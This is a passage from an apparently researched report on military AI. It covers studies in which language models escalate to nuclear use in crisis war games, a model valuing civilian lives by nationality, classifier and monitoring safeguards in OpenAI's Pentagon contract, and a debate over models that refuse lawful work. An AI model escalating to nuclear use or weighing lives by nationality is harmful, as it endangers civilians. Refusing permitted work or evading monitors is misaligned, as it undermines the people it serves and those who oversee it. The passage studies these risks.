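The brief's signers say that the best available systems are too unreliable for autonomous killing, which leaves open whether later ones might be good enough. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the AI companies likewise do not oppose lethal autonomous weapons altogether but think the weapons are not ready.

Irpan goes further, writing of fully autonomous weapons, "I don't want them to exist at all". He discusses reliability only for readers who assume these weapons should exist. He could sign the brief because his objection and the reliability argument lead to the same rule today. Other signatories may hold similar views, so the brief probably understates how strongly some of them object.

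People who say "never" mean different things by it. Human Rights Watch has made a technical prediction that automated systems may never match people at some tasks, such as reading subtle cues in human behaviour. Such a cue might show that a man with a rifle is trying to surrender. This prediction is a weak basis for a permanent ban, because it fails as soon as a machine reads such cues well, and predictions about what AI will never do have a poor record.

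The moral argument against autonomous killing applies however well the machine performs, unlike the "not yet" argument, which a good enough machine would satisfy. In March, a group of Catholic theologians and ethicists filed a separate brief arguing that it is reasonable to set clear boundaries around technology that can violate life and dignity. They cited the Vatican's opposition to autonomous weapons since at least 2013. On this view, only a person should decide to kill another person, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Anyone who holds this view has to accept that it could lead to more deaths.

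A joint statement published by Amnesty International USA rejects even the rule the signers propose. The organisations behind it say neither a "human in the loop" nor guardrails inside a model can currently prevent the deadly consequences of AI-accelerated targeting. They object to the speed and scale of the killing as well as the mistakes, so more accurate software would not satisfy them. It might worry them more if it let an army attack more people in a day.

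## Experiments on AI in escalation, targeting and human review

Researchers have begun to test the staff's technical argument against autonomous killing, which is that AI systems become unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. They have put language models in charge of fictional nuclear powers and tested image classifiers on vehicles in places absent from their training data. The results strongly support the argument, but there is much less evidence on whether a human reviewer would catch the mistakes.

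### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In the best-known experiment, reported in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it actually did. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear launch. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing.

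Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

All-out nuclear war was rarer, occurring three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme step, but the simulation raised it to all-out war under a rule that imitated accidents by randomly making some moves more severe. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so some of the battlefield use may also have been accidental.

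Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, whose other features may have contributed.

The 95% figure is the share of games with at least one nuclear use, and an average game had about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include at least one. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per decision. This is only a rough guide, because decisions in a real game affect one another, but a modest chance per decision can become near-certainty over a long crisis.

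Press coverage overstated the experiment's results. The New York Post reported in a headline that AI models were "more willing to start nuclear war than human counterparts", but Payne's games had no human players, so they cannot support that comparison. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) accepts the headline as accurate, though it argues that the fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats. King's College London, where Payne works, understated the results by announcing that the models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, when they had actually used the weapons.

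### How the set-up changes the answer

A larger study found far less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, and no other model did so in more than 1.9% of its answers. Each model recommended nuclear threats more often, in between 8% and 22% of its answers.

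At the other extreme, Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made a nuclear launch as attractive as possible. Nine models advised a country in the last round of a board game. Only that country had nuclear weapons, launching them would win the game immediately, and the prompt did not mention civilians. In one version, the country would have won without launching.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results:

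| What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A single question with five options | Under 2% of answers | Jensen and colleagues |
| A long crisis without a deadline | 17% of games | Payne |
| A crisis with a deadline | Every game | Payne |
| A board game that a launch was sure to win | 93–100% of runs | Touchent |

Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect whether a model launches. In Touchent's board game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs when its country was already winning. The English rate rose to 93% when Touchent added an instruction to write out all its analysis in English. An officer could easily add such a line in the hope of a more careful answer.

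The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers matched for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this variation comes from a setting that allows answers to differ between runs. A stricter setting would make the answers more repeatable without making them more likely to be right.

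### What the critics say about the games

Critics argue that the design of these experiments produces the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and expected the models to go to war. The models found ways to avoid war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in a game, rather than the model's own tendencies, drive escalation, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

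*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the models' escalation to their training texts. Books on nuclear strategy dwell on threats and resolve. Governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use their weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and their private doubts rarely reach the internet. Panda and Reddie also note that a game between language models is evidence about the models, not about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

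That last point is a good objection to using such games to predict wars, but it does not weaken the laboratory staff's warnings, which are about the models. A commander who consults a model during a war will usually have an objective, so it matters to the military if including one in the prompt is enough to make a cautious model aggressive.

The games also differ in how far the escalation goes. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and stalemates or pauses were more common than decisive victories.

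The games are weak evidence that a language model would start a nuclear war, but much stronger evidence for the staff's claim that people cannot predict how a model will act in conditions it has not been tested in. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.2's answers to Jensen and colleagues' questions would have badly misjudged how it would play a game with a deadline.

The games also support the staff's claim that outsiders often cannot tell why a model gave an answer. Payne collected about 780,000 words of the models' written reasoning, but researchers still disagree about whether the training texts, the later safety training or the goals in the prompt caused the escalation.

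Nobody in this debate proposes letting a model launch nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear use, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced the benchmark the company built with CSIS, says that AI should not make nuclear decisions. The nearer risk is decision support, in which a model drafts the options a leader chooses from. A model that includes a nuclear threat in one in five answers could make such threats seem routine.

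Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that language-model war games should not inform plans or policy unless someone has made a safety case that others can audit. Matlin sees a particular danger in letting a model both play a side and decide the outcomes, because its assumptions then shape the simulated world as well as the moves. On this view, a war game can reveal that a model is unsafe but cannot show that it is safe.

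### Earlier models and human players

Most of these experiments build on one that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. Rivera's team had five language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all the models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, although peaceful actions were more common than escalation and nuclear strikes were rare. According to the same paper, a 2025 study found similar behavior in 12 newer models.

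Rivera and colleagues' results also show how much a developer can change a model's behavior through training. GPT-4 never launched a nuclear weapon in their main runs. For a version of GPT-4 without the final training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, nuclear strikes made up about 7% of actions.

It is hard to tell whether newer models are more restrained, because the games have changed along with the models. The models in Payne's study planned deceptions and reasoned about what their opponents believed, but they also played longer games with more ways to escalate. Most of the models in these studies have been superseded, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

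*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a simulated crisis and found more mixed results. The study put 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams, which advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as people did, compared with only nine for GPT-4o.

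All three models favoured holding fire unless fired upon more often than the human teams did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the humans to use a new AI weapon, though only to pick out targets automatically. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to the outcome, so a simulated debate may lack the disagreements that could stop a real team from making a mistake.

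*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with students playing four crisis simulations. In the simulations with two rounds, both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round. The models picked the same action as the students 25–54% of the time in the first round, but only 16–33% in the second. A short test could therefore make a model seem more like a human adviser than it would be later in a crisis.

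These comparisons do not show that language models escalate more than people in general, because the students were not officers and the models Lamparth and colleagues tested are old.

### Recognising vehicles in unfamiliar places

The evidence on targeting is more direct. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images, which can show the ground at night and in bad weather. The classifier was right 96.8% of the time on new images from its training locations, but only 22.8% of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes it had not seen before. Random guessing would have scored 2.5%.

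To find out why, Shaya trained another version on the same pictures with the vehicles blanked out. It still identified 75.6% of the missing vehicles in the familiar places from the ground around them. A version given only the vehicle scored 30.8% in the new places, better than the version given the whole picture, because the background had been causing errors there.

Changing the viewing angle also reduced accuracy, which in a separate test averaged 57% when the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees from the nearest one in training, and 26% when the difference was 45 degrees. When Shaya supplied pictures from the new angle for all but a few vehicle types, the classifier identified those few correctly only 9% of the time with a 45-degree gap, compared with 22.4% when no type had pictures from that angle. It mostly labelled them as one of the types it had seen from the new angle.

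A military classifier trained on many pictures of missile launchers and few of local water tankers could make the same kind of mistake and label a tanker as a launcher. An officer who knows that the software recognises launchers well might be especially inclined to believe it.

In Shaya's results, the score of 96.8% was a poor guide to performance in other places, and that lesson applies to weapons too. The results do not give an error rate for a weapon, because an army could collect pictures from many more places, and confusing two models of car may not matter to a commander who only needs to know whether a vehicle is a tank.

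*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested ready-made detection software on 80 new military videos from France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The researchers work at European research institutes and defence companies, including Rheinmetall and Kongsberg. The software only had to find people and vehicles, and did not have to tell tanks from cars. The best program scored close to 30% on average precision, a measure that accounts for missed objects, false alarms and badly placed outlines. This does not mean that 70% of its detections were wrong, but it was a poor result on a task much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian.

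Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still essential. Their study is therefore a case against using off-the-shelf software for military image recognition, not against military image recognition in general. Extra training on civilian drone footage improved the programs' performance on views from the air but worsened it on views from the ground.

Both studies tested small, specialised programs rather than the frontier models that the signers of the court brief build. The claim that accuracy drops when conditions differ from those in training is well supported for these specialised programs.

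### Confidence and civilian lives

The staff also warned that a system can appear confident when it is wrong. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a related problem in radar detectors. Engineers often have no correct answers to check against in the field, so they estimate a detector's accuracy from its own outputs. These estimates tended to be too high when conditions changed. A commander who fires whenever the reported confidence is high enough would take the most unjustified risks in unfamiliar conditions.

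The warning about language models is different because they can also invent facts. The experiments above did not test this part of the warning for targeting work, since none measured how often a model adds a false detail to an intelligence report or how often an analyst notices.

There is little evidence on whether a model can weigh a military aim against civilian lives. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) presented five models with an enemy missile battery about to kill 1,000 of a country's civilians. Destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were American, in 13 when they were French and in 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian. GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi struck most of the time regardless of nationality.

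The law of war does not value civilians' lives differently by nationality, so Sonnet's pattern is a serious fault if it holds up. But this was an informal blog experiment with few runs, and the pattern was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5 and did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model. The results suggest that a military should test each model for such differences before using it, but they leave open the possibility that some models can weigh lives fairly.

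### Where AI can reduce errors

Some of the same research offers ways to make targeting safer. Showing the classifier only the vehicle raised Shaya's accuracy in new places by eight percentage points without changing the software's design. The radar study proposes a better way to estimate accuracy in the field, by comparing the detector's outputs with the mix of labels in its training data. This could warn an operator that conditions have changed before anyone relies on a bad label.

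AI can also help find weaknesses in AI systems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses models that handle both images and text to look for groups of images that a military-vehicle classifier keeps getting wrong, for example because of smoke or camouflage. Engineers who know that smoke causes errors can collect more smoky images or tell commanders not to rely on the classifier in smoke.

A speaker on a Lawfare podcast describes the argument that AI can separate real signals from noise faster than people can, and so give a president with only minutes to decide a better view of what is happening. The speaker replies that automated systems brought the world close to nuclear war several times during the Cold War, and that people stepped back and stopped it.

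Both points can be true, since a faster warning is valuable if someone still checks it. The Cold War cases show that people can catch a machine's mistake, but not how often they do. The cases are also a biased sample, because a mistake that no one caught might have started a war.

The US government's claim that automated targeting can harm fewer civilians is plausible, but none of these studies compared civilian deaths with and without AI.

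### Whether people catch the mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. The staff's case for human control and the Pentagon's assurance that people make the final decisions both depend on reviewers resisting this bias. In the earlier worked example, a careful reviewer caught 90% of the false flags and a hurried one caught 30%, but those figures were invented. The crisis games and recognition tests provide no real figures, because neither had officers checking a machine's proposed targets.

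The closest evidence comes from the human teams in Lamparth and colleagues' war game, who had to recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less so, and also varied the crew's level of training. Neither detail had a significant effect on the teams' recommendations.

If people set much the same rules for an accurate weapon and an inaccurate one, a human decision is a weaker safeguard than it appears. However, the experiment had only about 12 teams for each combination of accuracy and training, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The teams were also writing general rules, not checking individual targets under time pressure. Their behaviour is a reason to test human review but does not show that it fails.

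The largest gap in these experiments is the effect of time pressure on human reviewers. Deadlines affected the models in Payne's games, but the games don't show how a deadline would affect an officer with 20 seconds to check a name.

An armed force could measure this fairly cheaply by planting false targets in a training exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. Twenty false targets at each pace would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 90% from one of 30%, whereas certifying that software makes almost no mistakes takes thousands of trials. The reviewers should see the original evidence in some runs and only the machine's summary in others. Reviewers who know that some targets are fake will probably look harder than they would in a war, so the results would be closer to a best case.

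## OpenAI's Pentagon contract and the disagreement among its staff

A laboratory can check how officers use its model, or block a use it has ruled out, only if its contract gives it the necessary access. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the agreement gave it this access and protected the same red lines as Anthropic's. The agreement also let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI's staff disagreed about how much protection the safeguards offered given that phrase.

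### From a ban on military use to GenAI.mil

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses. OpenAI removed those words that month and told The Washington Times (2024) that it had changed its policies for clarity. A week later, the press reported that OpenAI was working on software projects for the Pentagon, according to Fortune (2024).

In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons company, on defences against drones. The Washington Post reported that employees asked in internal messages how OpenAI could keep the technology from being used against aircraft with people aboard. Executives replied that the work was limited to defensive systems. That did not fully answer the question, because a system that defends a base can also shoot down a crewed aircraft.

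OpenAI announced on 9 February 2026 that it would deploy ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that OpenAI's leaders had deliberated for months before signing over whether employees would accept the deployment, because the Pentagon wanted all lawful uses there too.

### Altman's memo and the deal a day later

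On the evening of 26 February, Altman wrote to staff that OpenAI had long opposed the use of AI for "mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons". He also wanted people to stay involved in high-stakes automated decisions. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* quotes a second passage, in which he said he hoped to sign a contract covering every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons".

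The first passage states a principle, whereas the second depends on what the law forbids and what a model on a remote server can do. The word "offensive" also leaves room for defensive autonomous weapons. The agreement turned out to be much closer to the second passage.

The next afternoon, just after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Altman told a staff meeting that a deal was taking shape. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that, according to Altman, the government would let OpenAI build its own safety systems and would not force it to make a model perform a task the model had refused. The government was also willing to name OpenAI's red lines in the contract. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for OpenAI's leaders, who accepted that security officials could not do their jobs without it.

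Altman announced the agreement a few hours later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) reported that he described one of its principles as "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". Responsibility is a weaker requirement than human control, because a commander who sends out drones that pick their own targets can be held responsible for what they hit without having approved any of the attacks.

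OpenAI defended signing in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day. The company wrote that the US military needs strong models because its potential adversaries are adopting them, and that OpenAI wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the laboratories. It asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms and opposed Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Altman's position also had a democratic argument in its favor, since the Pentagon, unlike OpenAI, answers to an elected government.

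### The clause on autonomous weapons

OpenAI published only extracts from the contract. The weapons clause bars the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Similarly, the contract bars the model from taking over other high-stakes decisions only where existing rules already require a person's approval.

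The clause therefore adds very little to what was already forbidden. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot, so senior officials could approve the radar-hunting drones in the earlier example, and the clause would then not stop an OpenAI model from directing them. The extract also requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, which the directive already requires.

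*On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* also says of such wording that the Pentagon can change its own rules at almost any time, and that a customer limited to lawful purposes does not breach the contract by doing something only arguably illegal. That covers a good deal in national security, where courts have settled few questions.

OpenAI responded to the first point by saying that its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this only in part. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control gives no date, and a Pentagon lawyer could read "requires" there as meaning whatever the policy requires at the time. This difference began to matter in June, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. Another part of the contract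 may settle the question, but OpenAI has not published any part that does.

### The surveillance clause and its amendment

The first version of the surveillance clause barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information" but did not cover information anyone can buy. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon could have bought location records, browsing histories and financial data from brokers, a practice Amodei had objected to.

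After a weekend of criticism, Altman went back to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, and on 2 March OpenAI published new contract language. It bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

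The amendment closed one gap, but critics thought the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" created another. When an agency collects foreigners' messages in bulk, it also collects messages from Americans who write to them, and the government has long treated this as incidental and lawful. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI called the wording a "get out of jail free card" in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

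Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the contract excluded the intelligence agencies, because such an exclusion would keep OpenAI's models out of much of the intelligence work on the war with Iran. Carson was not a neutral critic, since he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but OpenAI could have answered him by publishing the clause. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, had promised to explain the terms more fully, then told a user on X that she was not obliged to share contract language.

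CNN noted, in a report carried by KQ2, that the amendment did not address autonomous weapons. Public anger had centred on the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting such surveillance, so it gave up little by agreeing to the amendment. A stricter weapons clause would have limited what commanders could do in a war.

### How the safeguards are meant to work

OpenAI's main defence was that its red lines did not depend on the contract's wording. It claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, including Anthropic's, because OpenAI had added technical and human checks.

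One safeguard is that OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, on servers that its software can monitor, and not on "edge" devices such as the computer aboard a drone. A model on a distant server can't help a drone once jamming has cut its radio link, so OpenAI concluded that its models could not power a fully autonomous weapon.

Restricting a model to the cloud keeps it from controlling a drone that is out of contact, but many weapons have a working link for at least part of their flight. A model on a server could assign targets to a group of drones before jamming begins and leave small programs aboard to finish the attack. Bondar and Mande, the CSIS analysts, argue that the lethal decision is moving into that kind of coordinating software. Cloud-only use also does not prevent decision support, since a headquarters computer can query a server as easily as an office computer can.

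OpenAI also keeps "full discretion" over what it calls its safety stack. This includes the model's training, which teaches it to refuse some requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that check whether a use crosses a red line. OpenAI wrote that it could run and update these classifiers, and so verify independently that the Pentagon was keeping to the limits. If so, it has a large advantage over Anthropic, which could not see or block forbidden uses of Claude on classified networks.

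That makes the Pentagon's consent puzzling. Michael had objected to Anthropic partly because a supplier might interfere during an operation, and a company that controls live classifiers can do that more easily than one that cannot reach its model once it is installed. Perhaps the Pentagon trusted OpenAI more, or perhaps the two sides understood the control differently. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, raised the second possibility about the contract as a whole. He told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the doubts only by releasing the contract.

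As the last safeguard, OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI did not explain whether these employees see individual requests or what they can stop. They could read only a sample of the requests that a department of almost three million people might make, though a good sample would still reveal a pattern of misuse.

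A contract document dated 27 February, which the government released months later, describes part of the engineers' job. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), they help government staff install and use the system, and OpenAI can send them to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. An engineer posted there would learn far more than Anthropic could about how officers use the model, but reporting that use would be awkward because the engineer is also there to make the system useful to the command. The government blacked out the document's entire "System Oversight" section, which might resolve this conflict.

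If the Pentagon broke the terms, OpenAI could end the contract. But it would first have to learn of the violation, and ending the contract would not undo any strike already carried out.

On 3 March Altman told his staff that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on where the technology was suitable, but did not want the company's opinion on whether a military action was a good idea, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* reported him as saying that an employee might approve of the Iran strike and oppose the Venezuela operation, but "You don't get to weigh in on that".

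Under that division, an engineer may warn that a model confuses water tankers with missile launchers in snow, and the Pentagon decides whether to strike anyway. This reasonably separates technical advice from political authority, but it is harder to apply when the engineer advises that no current model is reliable enough for the task, because that technical judgment implies an operational decision not to use one.

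### The objections from OpenAI's staff

Several employees criticised the deal under their own names. Fortune (2026) reported that Leo Gao, who works on keeping powerful models aligned with human intentions, accused OpenAI of accepting use for "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to suggest further limits. The published weapons clause largely supports his charge, but it applies less well to the cloud-only restriction, which does keep the models off the drones themselves.

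Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think "this deal was worth it". He also said he was proud to work somewhere people could speak their minds, according to KVIA. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher, asked for independent lawyers to analyse the amended language on employees' behalf. Employees could not judge the agreement from extracts any better than outsiders could.

Others objected mainly to the haste. An employee told CNN that many colleagues accepted the need to support the government in its competition with China, but felt that OpenAI had rushed such an important contract. Altman admitted the day after the announcement that the deal "was definitely rushed", and told staff on 2 March that it had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

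### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, who had joined OpenAI from Meta in November 2024 to build up its hardware and robotics work, resigned on 7 March. Early reports called her the head of robotics. OpenAI corrected them in a statement published in The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026), saying that she was not a researcher and had been responsible for hardware and operations within the robotics division, which someone else led.

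In a post quoted in Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), the robotics leader wrote that "AI has an important role in national security", but that "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She added that her decision to resign "was about principle, not people", and that she respected Altman and was proud of the team's work.

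In a later post, she called it "a governance concern first and foremost" and wrote that such questions were "too important for deals or announcements to be rushed", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*. She objected that OpenAI had announced the agreement "without the guardrails defined".

Her reasons were narrower than the headlines about them. A slower process with clear limits might have satisfied her, even if it had led to a Pentagon contract. She did not argue that the models were too unreliable to choose targets, as the signers of the court brief did two days later, or that OpenAI should refuse military work. But her phrase "human authorization" is stricter than anything in the published clauses, because it implies that somebody approves the use of lethal force beforehand, whether or not Pentagon policy requires it.

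OpenAI replied that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. This answered a complaint about the red lines themselves, but OpenAI did not address how it had decided on them in a week, while Hegseth was threatening a competitor.

### Boaz Barak's defence

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wrote the fullest defence of the contract by a member of staff, speaking only for himself. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, he admits that he would rather OpenAI worked on science, healthcare and education than on weapons or spying, and that he would prefer another company to do such work if someone has to. He supports the contract because he sees it as a chance to build protections that did not exist before.

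Barak is glad that the contract rules out directing lethal autonomous weapons, which he considers "a very bad idea" given the current state of AI safety. But he doubts that the ban prevents anything, because a large general-purpose model is a poor choice for steering a drone, and the main advantage of autonomous drones is resistance to jamming, which requires the model to run on the drone itself. He thinks it more likely that OpenAI's models will eventually help people select targets, as Claude was reportedly doing in Iran. He calls that use "a very heavy burden" and wants very extensive testing for safety and reliability before OpenAI allows it on any scale.

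Barak's candid account of the risk weakens OpenAI's public case for the contract. The company's red line covers the use that Barak considers unrealistic. The published clauses neither limit the use he expects nor require testing for it, unless the Pentagon counts target-ranking software as part of a weapon. The testing he asks for depends on OpenAI's own resolve and on what Barak reports as Altman's promise to begin with the least risky and most familiar work.

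He thinks critics paid too much attention to the contract's wording. In his view, a contract mainly records a shared understanding, and the real test will be the safeguards OpenAI builds and how well it can monitor what happens. He argues that no safety system is perfect, but that one meant to prevent mass surveillance doesn't have to be, because surveillance on that scale takes so many requests.

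A short calculation supports him. If the system catches a forbidden request with probability *d*, the chance that it catches at least one out of *n* is

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Even if *d* is only 1%, somebody who makes 500 requests has a better than 99% chance of setting off an alarm. But the formula assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught, and it may overstate the chance of detection because 500 requests with the same harmless wording might all get through. Barak himself notes a related problem, that a model asked to audit a taxpayer may have no way of knowing that an official chose that person for political reasons.

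The argument does not apply to killing, because a single request can produce a wrong target. In that case *n* is 1, and the chance of catching that request is *d*. A system that catches nine bad requests in ten is excellent protection against mass surveillance, but it would still let one bad strike in ten go ahead. For lethal decisions, the safeguards would have to be much better than the ones Barak has in mind, or a person would have to check the evidence before each attack.

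Barak also proposes that laboratories measure the risk of AI-enabled surveillance and repression, as they already do for bioweapons, and that they publish at least their process when the results are secret. He is confident that researchers could develop these measurements given enough time, but he is less sure they will have enough time.

### The Pentagon's request for models that rarely refuse

In September 2026 new documents raised doubts about one of the safeguards Altman had described to staff, that the model would be allowed to refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) drew on records the government released after the news site sued for them. One was a version of OpenAI's contract, labelled P00003, under which the company would test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as national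 security models that "have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI denied having agreed to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document appeared to be a Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract did not contain it. The Pentagon also said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

The records leave some doubt about whether the version with the phrase was the one signed. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate document shows that OpenAI and the government both signed off on an expanded P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before the classified agreement. The Justice Department lawyer handling the lawsuit first confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said that this version was not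 final and the correct document would follow. The 27 February agreement has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

The Pentagon very probably asked for such models, but there is no proof that OpenAI agreed to supply them. The request alone shows that officials saw refusals as a defect to reduce at about the time OpenAI was preparing to present them as a protection.

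Officials had some reason to want "minimal refusal" from the models. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for an air strike, although ranking targets is lawful work for an air force. It might also hesitate to answer a medic's question about nerve agents. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, took "minimal refusal" to mean little or no safeguards. Her reading is plausible, but the document does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

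That omission matters because a contract that asks only for a minimal refusal rate rewards engineers for making the model carry out requests it should refuse. In a hypothetical case, officers make 1,000 requests, of which 20 cross a red line, and the model refuses those 20 along with 100 legitimate ones, a refusal rate of 12%. Engineers can lower the rate to 2% by correcting the 100 mistakes, which benefits everyone. They can lower it further only by making the model carry out some of the 20 forbidden requests. A contract could avoid this by setting separate targets for wrongful refusals and for forbidden requests.

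Khlaaf also worried about private companies deciding on targeting recommendations or on the guardrails for a state's forces, because these are obligations of the state. Defence officials had made nearly the same complaint about Anthropic, though they wanted fewer limits and she wants stronger ones.

Some staff continued their opposition after March. In June, three months after the first court brief, OpenAI and Google employees filed a second one in support of Anthropic. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a separate dispute. One of them, Wang, had asked for independent lawyers to examine the Pentagon contract. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers said they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's interests. The researchers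 feared that the way OpenAI explained the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly. If they are right, that also weakens the Pentagon agreement, which relies on OpenAI's own researchers to notice and report misuse on secret networks.

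## Google's classified contract and the campaign inside the company to stop it

Google signed an agreement for classified work on 27 April 2026, two months after OpenAI did. It seems to have kept even less control than OpenAI over how the Pentagon uses its models. Alex Turner, the Google DeepMind research scientist behind the February petition to Jeff Dean, spent those two months trying to prevent the agreement.

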